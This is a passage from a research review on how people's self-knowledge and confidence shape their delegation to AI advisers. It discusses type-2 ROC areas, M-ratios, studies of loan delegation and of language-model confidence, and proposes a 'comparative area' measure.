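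The exercise dealt with systematic bias towards or away from reminders. It suits people like officer B, who only needs a different cut-off, but it might not help someone like officer C.

Lowering confidence doesn't always change behaviour. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* describes an experiment by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people copied a pattern and could either memorise it or keep looking back at it. False feedback made some of them less confident in their memory. They thought they had relied more on looking back, but their recorded behaviour hadn't changed. People may decide about each reminder deliberately but look back at a pattern almost automatically. Delegating a loan file is more like setting a reminder, so the experiment is only weak evidence that lowering confidence would leave delegation unchanged. It does show why studies should record delegation instead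 of asking people how much they delegated.

Delegation also depends on people's beliefs about the aid. *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection* cites experiments in which people offloaded less when they expected the aid to be unreliable or expected offloading to be inefficient.

### People who overrate or underrate themselves

Overconfident people also ask for less advice, from both humans and AI, according to the review *Advice from artificial intelligence*. But most people in these studies are overconfident, so it is hard to tell whether they ask for less advice because they are poorly calibrated or simply because they are highly confident. For overconfident people, lower confidence and better calibration are nearly the same thing. The two can be separated only in people who underrate themselves, because their calibration improves when their confidence rises.

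In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions, estimated how well they had done and received advice from an AI. People who overestimated their performance relied on the AI significantly less than others. Some participants then took a tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes.

The tutorial made people's estimates of their own performance more accurate. Those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI somewhat more appropriately, but not to a statistically significant degree. Those who had underestimated themselves also became more accurate, but they used the AI significantly less well and got worse results. Even before the tutorial, people who underestimated themselves had used the AI better than people whose estimates were accurate.

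Both results make sense if people's level of confidence affects how much they rely on the AI. When the AI is more accurate than she is, someone who underrates herself benefits from that mistake because she follows the AI more often. Correcting the mistake removes the benefit unless she also learns how good the AI is. However, the tutorial may have changed more than confidence. It also aimed to show that the AI's advice could be wrong, and He and colleagues suspect it left some people feeling superior to the AI.

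The results are about people's estimates of their total scores, not their doubts about individual answers. Skill also affects such comparisons, because someone who does badly on a test has more room to overestimate her score and may also be worse at judging when the AI's answer makes sense.

### Studies that measured efficiency

In *Know Thyself*, Taudien, Walzner and colleagues (2024) described their study as the first to apply metacognitive efficiency to work with AI. They measured 51 people's metacognitive efficiency and how well each person did with an AI's advice. People who were better at the task needed higher efficiency to improve with the AI's help.

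A plausible reason is that a person who is right half the time can improve by following an AI that is right 77% of the time on items picked at random. A person who is right 90% of the time would lose accuracy that way, so to improve she has to find the few items on which the AI is more likely to be right than she is.

*Knowing (Not) to Know* cites this study as evidence that people with high metacognitive ability delegate more appropriately, but the participants received advice and did not delegate. The study was also exploratory and small. Noise in the M-ratio can reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to an observed 0.25, which a study of 51 people would detect only about 40% of the time.

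In a master's thesis, *The reciprocal influence of human and AI metacognition in human–AI collaboration*, Chiu (2026) divided 65 people into two groups by their M-ratio on a dot-judging task. They then worked with an AI to sort Chinese words into related sets. The high and low M-ratio groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. People with high M-ratios more often questioned the AI's suggestions and rejected sets it had proposed earlier. Those with low M-ratios tended more to let the AI lead, particularly when it gave no indication of its confidence.

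This is weak evidence against a link between efficiency and results. Dividing people into high and low groups loses information, and someone who monitors her judgements of dots well may not monitor her knowledge of words equally well. The participants also discussed their answers with the AI, so they could check its reasoning, which people can't do when they delegate.

In *Metacognitions in AI-augmented decision-making*, Jussupow describes a plan to test whether people's metacognitive accuracy without AI predicts their performance with it. The data come from a larger study, in which 117 medical students and doctors rated their confidence in 150 diagnoses from CT scans, first without AI and then with it. Measuring metacognitive accuracy without AI is important because using AI may itself affect self-knowledge. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people who made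 diagnostic decisions unaided had better-calibrated confidence than people who had support with memory or judgement. Researchers who measure calibration while people use AI may therefore mistake an effect of delegation for a cause of it.

### What predicted delegation?

The table sorts the evidence by what the researchers measured about people's self-knowledge.

| Measure | Study | Relation to delegation or a similar choice |
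|---|---|---|
| Level of confidence | Boldt and Gilbert | Less confident people set more reminders |
| Level of confidence | *Knowing (Not) to Know*, loans | Lower confidence accounted for the whole rise in delegation, by the mediation analysis |
| Calibration | *Knowing (Not) to Know*, flats | Lower overconfidence accounted for 23% of the rise in delegation, by the same method |
| Calibration | He and colleagues | Better calibration went with worse use of advice in people who had underrated themselves |
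| Confidence gap between easy and hard items | *Knowing (Not) to Know*, loans | The gap widened in the group that delegated better |
| M-ratio | Taudien and colleagues | Better performers needed a higher ratio to gain from advice |
| M-ratio | Chiu | No significant difference in accuracy with an AI |

People's level of confidence is the best-supported predictor, but of how much they delegate rather than how well. The right amount to delegate depends on the AI, so becoming less confident improves a person's delegation only if she had been delegating too little.

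How much people should delegate also depends on their purpose. When the purpose is to learn, delegating less can be better even when the AI's answer is right. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people practised fractions with an AI assistant that gave full solutions on request. Between exercises, some saw feedback on how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. The feedback cut the odds of asking for a full solution by about half and raised scores on a later test without AI.

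Sensitivity should matter most for choosing the right items, and nobody has tested that person by person.

Such a study would have to separate the possible causes. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* shows one way to do this, treating differences between a person and an adviser in accuracy, average confidence and metacognitive sensitivity as separate influences on how far the person follows the advice. A delegation study could likewise separate the effects of each person's skill, average confidence and type-2 ROC area, and add their beliefs about the AI.

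The loan experiment already has most of the data needed to test this. It recorded each person's confidence before answering, their choice to keep or delegate, and their own answer on all 25 loans they had seen, about 3,800 decisions in total. Researchers could compute each person's area from half of the loans and check on the other half whether people with larger areas delegated more of the loans they got wrong and fewer of the loans they got right.

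Each person's area would be very noisy, with a standard error of about 0.12 even with all 25 loans. If people's true areas had a standard deviation of 0.05, chance would account for more than four-fifths of the variance in the measured areas. A hierarchical model could use the data more efficiently, but failing to find a link in 152 people would still be weak evidence that none exists.

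## Can people's knowledge of when an AI is right be measured the same way?

In the loan experiment in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, people rated how likely they were to predict a loan correctly, and how likely the AI was, before deciding whether to delegate it. Researchers can score both ratings in the same way, because calculating the area under the type-2 curve requires only a rating for each answer and whether that answer was right, no matter who gave it. If Dana rated her confidence in the AI's predictions for her 100 files, the area would show how well her ratings separate its 77 right predictions from its 23 wrong ones.

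Gamma, calibration error and the Brier score carry over just as easily, but they measure a different ability. Steyvers and Peters distinguish metacognition from theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, on the grounds that people have privileged access to their own thoughts. Dana can feel herself hesitate over a thin file, but she has no such access to the AI, so she has to go by its answer, its wording, its past results and her own view of the applicant. Her own view can be an advantage, because she may have noticed something the AI missed.

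### Why meta-d' does not transfer

The meta-d' calculation assumes that the rating and the answer come from the same impression. Dana would switch her own prediction if she gave it less than a 50% chance of being right, but she can't switch the AI's. If she spots a forged payslip that the AI accepted, she can reasonably give its prediction a 5% chance.

Vera, the officer with a d' of 1.5 and perfect self-monitoring, shows what this does to the numbers. Suppose she sees each of the AI's predictions and rates it by how strongly her own impression of the applicant supports it. Half the applicants default, neither she nor the AI leans towards either answer, and the AI's mistakes have nothing to do with her impressions. Her support for the AI's prediction then follows a normal curve with mean d'/2 when the AI is right and −d'/2 when it is wrong, where d' is her own skill. The area is the chance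 that a draw from the first curve exceeds a draw from the second:

area = Φ(d'/√2)

For Vera this is 0.86, well above the 0.73 for her own answers. She can compare the AI's predictions with her own, but she has no second opinion when judging her own.

A self-monitor would need a d' of about 2.5 to reach an area of 0.86. Dividing that value by the AI's d' would give the M-ratio.

| AI's d' | AI's accuracy | Vera's area for the AI's predictions | "M-ratio" |
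|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.86 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 77% | 0.86 | 1.7 |
| 3.0 | 93% | 0.86 | 0.8 |

Vera knows the same amount in every row, and her ratings separate right from wrong predictions equally well. The ratio changes only because the AI does. The answers now depend on the AI's information, and Vera may have more information than the AI or less, so 1 is neither the maximum ratio nor a target.

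### What to compare the area with

Vera's own skill is one possible replacement for the AI's d'. Reversing the formula gives

√2 × z(area) / d'

where d' is the person's skill when she answers alone. Vera scores 1. An officer with the same skill but an area of 0.70 scores about 0.5, so she is using only part of what she knows about applicants when she judges the AI's predictions.

A cruder version doesn't require normal curves. Suppose an officer writes down her own predictions first, then trusts the AI whenever it agrees with her. In a two-choice task where the AI's errors are unrelated to hers, her area equals her accuracy, so Dana's would be 0.70. If her ratings give a smaller area than this, she is neglecting her own knowledge.

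Both versions depend on how much the officer's errors overlap with the AI's. If the forged payslip fools the officer too, her impression agrees with the AI's wrong answer, and her area falls even though she is using everything she knows. A researcher can account for this in the agreement check by calculating its area from the actual answers of the officer and the AI.

The AI's own confidence can also serve as a benchmark. A person who read that confidence perfectly, and knew nothing else, would have the same area as the AI. This comparison also works for questions with many possible answers, and it shows how much of the AI's information about its own errors reaches the person reading its answers.

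### Judging an answer one has seen

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for three language models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and their confidence was the probability they assigned to the option they chose. GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers then asked it whether its answer was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence.

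The researchers selected about 350 questions per model so that the model's confidence varied widely. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 of these questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence.

| Model | Model's accuracy | Area for the model's own confidence | Average area for people |
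|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Measured from 0.5, which is chance, people's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones between a third and two-fifths as well as the models' own confidence did. The gap may be somewhat smaller than this, because the formula in the article gives no credit when a right and a wrong answer have the same rating, whereas the usual calculation gives half. If the researchers used the formula as written, people's areas are too low, since people tend to reuse round numbers, which creates ties. But the researchers also say they followed the Mann-Whitney method, which does give half credit, so the formula may just be a simplification.

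The participants knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. An area of about 0.59 is therefore roughly what people get from reading an explanation they can't check. People who knew the subject might do much better. In a two-choice task, someone with an independent d' of only 1 could reach an area of 0.76, as high as the area for GPT-3.5's own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues compared people who expected to get more than half the questions on a topic right with those who expected to get fewer, and found no clear difference for GPT-3.5 (0.600 against 0.579). But people may be poor at estimating their own expertise.

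### Long explanations and honest wording

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers made each model write that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, whatever its actual confidence, and give a long explanation, a short one or none. People believed answers more when the model wrote that it was sure, and also when the explanation was longer. The long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average area was 0.54 with a long explanation and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", and the data favoured no difference. In signal-detection terms, length changed people's bias without improving their sensitivity. All these areas are low partly because people followed the wording, which was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

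To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "not sure" when its confidence was low. People's areas were higher on these ratings than with the default explanations for all three models, and their calibration was better too. This is a simulation, because no participant worked with a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Participants who did might have learned to rely more on the wording, and the gain might have been larger.

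Much of this gain comes from people passing on the model's knowledge. Someone who only repeated the AI's stated confidence would get the same area as the AI without adding any knowledge of their own. To see whether people add anything, a researcher would have to compute the area separately for answers on which the AI was about equally confident, just as Omar's area had to be computed separately for plain and murky files.

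Matched wording improved people's judgement of the models but did not raise their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, because those who correctly doubted a model's answer usually had no better one.

These models are several generations old. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) provides more recent evidence on the benchmark. It reviews how well models' confidence separates right from wrong answers to factual questions, and most of the areas it reports are between 0.70 and 0.85. The studies it cites include GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, so the range may not hold for the leading models of 2026. Separation at this level is also far from perfect. In the paper's simulation of a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an area of 0.71, cutting the errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. With an area of 0.85, it still meant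 discarding about 28%.

The benchmark also depends on how researchers obtain the AI's confidence. According to Steyvers and Peters, a model's internal probabilities generally separate right from wrong answers better than the confidence it states in words. The same person would therefore seem better at judging the AI when compared with its stated confidence than with its internal probabilities.

### Predicting success before seeing the answer

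A delegator has less to go on, because she decides before the AI's answer appears. Vera reached 0.86 by comparing each prediction with her own impression, which she couldn't have done without seeing the predictions. A delegator can only use features of the file that predict how accurate the AI will be. If the AI is equally accurate on every kind of file, nobody can do better than 0.5 in the long run, however well they know it. A low area measured before the answer appears may therefore mean that no feature of the files predicted the AI's accuracy.

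Dana might assume that the AI is less accurate on the files she finds hard, and rate its answers by her confidence in her own. Her area would then be 0.72 with the similar AI, which is least accurate on the same files as she is, and 0.50 with the even one. With the opposite AI, which is most accurate on the files she finds hardest, her area would be 0.34, which is worse than chance.

People seem to make this assumption less about AI than about other people. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI systems about as accurate on each topic as the people they replaced.

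Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did and another person to get 0.8 more. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimate for the other person but hardly changed it for the AI.

Two-thirds of the participants saw the actual scores after each set. Their estimates improved over the first four to six sets and then changed little. At the end, they still expected the more accurate AI systems to get about 0.6 more questions right than equally accurate people. The less accurate systems got about 3 fewer questions right than the participants did, but the participants came to expect about the same score from the AI as from themselves. If they had been delegating, they would have given such an AI too much work.

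Participants learned that the AI was better at some topics than others, but they underestimated the differences. They expected skill at one topic to carry over to the rest more for an AI than for a person, and their estimates for each topic stayed too close to the AI's overall average. This suggests that people learn an AI's general level faster than its particular strengths. Knowing the general level helps someone decide how much to delegate, but it can't raise the area, which depends on telling the items the AI gets right from those it gets wrong. Kelly and colleagues asked about sets of 12 questions, so their data can't be used to compute an area for single items.

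### Generalising from one answer to another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), people estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a particular question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they left their estimate unchanged. The researchers trained a small language model on 18,480 of these judgements to predict when people would revise. That model predicts revisions more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

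Some generalisations that would be safe to make about a person fail for an AI. For example, Llama-2 70B, a language model from Meta, correctly worked out which position a football player held after several players had swapped places. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

The researchers argue that a better model can therefore give worse results when people use it. For example, two models might both do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Someone who tries the second model may conclude that it can do all mathematics, and then get more wrong answers from it than from the first.

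Their evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. They scored eight models by how well people's estimated beliefs matched the models' right and wrong answers, with different penalties for trusting a wrong answer. GPT-4 did best when both kinds of mistake counted equally (0.569). It did worst when the penalty suited a user who wants to be 99% sure, but the scores were then almost identical, from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. At that penalty, the score mostly reflects how strongly people believe in wrong answers, and the average belief was a little over 60% for both models, far below what a user who insists on 99% would need before trusting either. The beliefs were also predictions from the small language model, and each score came from 500 sampled pairs of questions. Vafa and colleagues show how people's expectations can go wrong, but they don't show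 that this gets worse with better models.

The loan experiment comes closest to providing the data a type-2 analysis needs. Its participants rated their confidence in the AI on each loan before delegating, and the researchers know which loans the AI got wrong. The article uses these ratings to check whether explanations changed people's view of the AI, and finds that they lowered confidence by about 2.4 points on loans that people find hard and 2.3 points on easy ones. This comparison is little help in judging whether people could tell which loans the AI would get wrong, because the researchers sorted the loans by how well people did on them, not how well the AI did. Comparing each person's ratings with the AI's results on the same loans would give an area under the type-2 curve for that person.

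### Comparing oneself with the AI

A person could have a large area under the type-2 ROC curve for judging when the AI is right and still delegate badly. Her choice to delegate matters only when exactly one of them would be right, so she needs to distinguish the items only she would get right from those only the AI would.

One way to measure this is to subtract a person's confidence in the AI from her confidence in herself on each item. The researcher then keeps the items that only the person or only the AI got right, and computes the chance that a random item the person got right has a larger difference than a random item the AI got right. We call this chance the comparative area. The calculation is the same as for the type-2 area, but with different groups of items.

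Each point on the curve behind this area corresponds to a cut-off. If she keeps every item on which the difference is above that cut-off, the point's height and horizontal position are the fractions she keeps of the two groups. Together with the sizes of the groups, these fractions determine the team's gain in accuracy over the AI alone, however much her errors and the AI's overlap.

We can test this with Dana's files. In the table, we assume that she knows how accurate each AI is at each of her four confidence levels, and that within each level her errors are unrelated to the AI's.

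| | Even AI | Similar AI | Opposite AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area for her own answers | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Area for the AI's answers | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Comparative area | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Best team accuracy | 82.2% | 77.0% | 87.0% |

Only the comparative area ranks the three AIs correctly. Dana is best at predicting the similar AI's errors, but this doesn't help her, because that AI fails mostly on files where she would fail too.

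In this example, her confidence in herself would rank the files in the same order as the difference does. Rating the AI tells her where to put the cut-off, but doesn't help her choose between files. Rating it would help her choose if its accuracy varied for reasons unrelated to her confidence, for instance because it was trained on few farm loans. A researcher can measure how much it helps by computing the comparative area twice, once from self-confidence alone and once from the difference. This would also test the claim in *Knowing (Not) to Know* that people delegate because they doubt themselves, not because they compare themselves with the AI. If the claim is right, self-confidence alone should predict their choices about as well as the difference does.

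### Trying it on real delegators

The published averages from the loan experiment allow a rough calculation based on people's choices to keep or delegate instead of their ratings. It assumes that people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, and that people kept loans at their usual rate when they and the AI were both right or both wrong. The comparative area is then about 0.49 without explanations and 0.54 with them, which fits the earlier estimate that only the group with explanations chose better than chance.

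In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) collected all the data needed to compute the comparative area from ratings. They asked 240 participants to predict whether each of 12 people earned more than $50,000 a year. For each profile, participants separately rated how well suited they and the AI were to the task, then decided whether to delegate. Afterwards, they made all 12 predictions themselves.

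One group received no extra information. A second saw how income varied with features such as occupation, a third saw how the AI's accuracy varied with those features, and a fourth saw both. Team accuracy was higher than in the first group by 1.7 points with the income information, 2.5 points with the accuracy information and 7.2 points with both. Only the last difference was statistically significant.

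More delegation can't explain most of the 7.2 points. The group with both kinds of information delegated about 0.7 more profiles out of 12 than the group with none. People in a pre-test got 57% right, so delegating 0.7 more profiles at random would have added at most about 2.5 points, even with a perfect AI. The income information may also have improved people's own predictions, but it did little for the group that saw only that information. The rest of the gain most likely came from better choices about which profiles to delegate.

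It makes sense that people needed both, because learning that the AI is right about 70% of farmers helps someone only if she also has some idea of how well she would judge them herself. In a mediation analysis, ratings of the AI's suitability and of each profile's difficulty accounted for part of the gain, so people's views of both the AI and themselves seem to have mattered.

### Limits of the comparative area

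Subtracting one rating from another treats both as amounts on the same scale. If someone always rates the AI 20 points too high, all her differences shift by the same amount and the area stays the same. But if her ratings of herself range from 50% to 100% while her ratings of the AI stay between 70% and 75%, the differences will mostly reflect her self-confidence, even if she knows a good deal about the AI. Spitzer and colleagues asked about suitability, not the probability of being right, so it is less certain that the two scales match. A researcher could ask a single question instead: "Who is more likely to be right about this file, you or the AI?"

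The comparative area also needs more items than the ordinary one, because only files that exactly one of the two gets right are informative. With the even AI, that leaves about 39 of Dana's 100 files, 16 that only she gets right and 23 that only the AI gets right. The standard error is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for the area based on her own answers. In the loan experiment, each person would have had about 12 informative loans out of 25, giving a standard error of about 0.18. That is too large to rank individuals, but an average over 152 people could still show whether the group did better than chance.

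A more accurate AI makes this problem worse. If the AI were right on 95% of files, regardless of whether Dana got them right, she would be right and the AI wrong on three or four files in 100. It would take more than 400 files to find 16 such cases.
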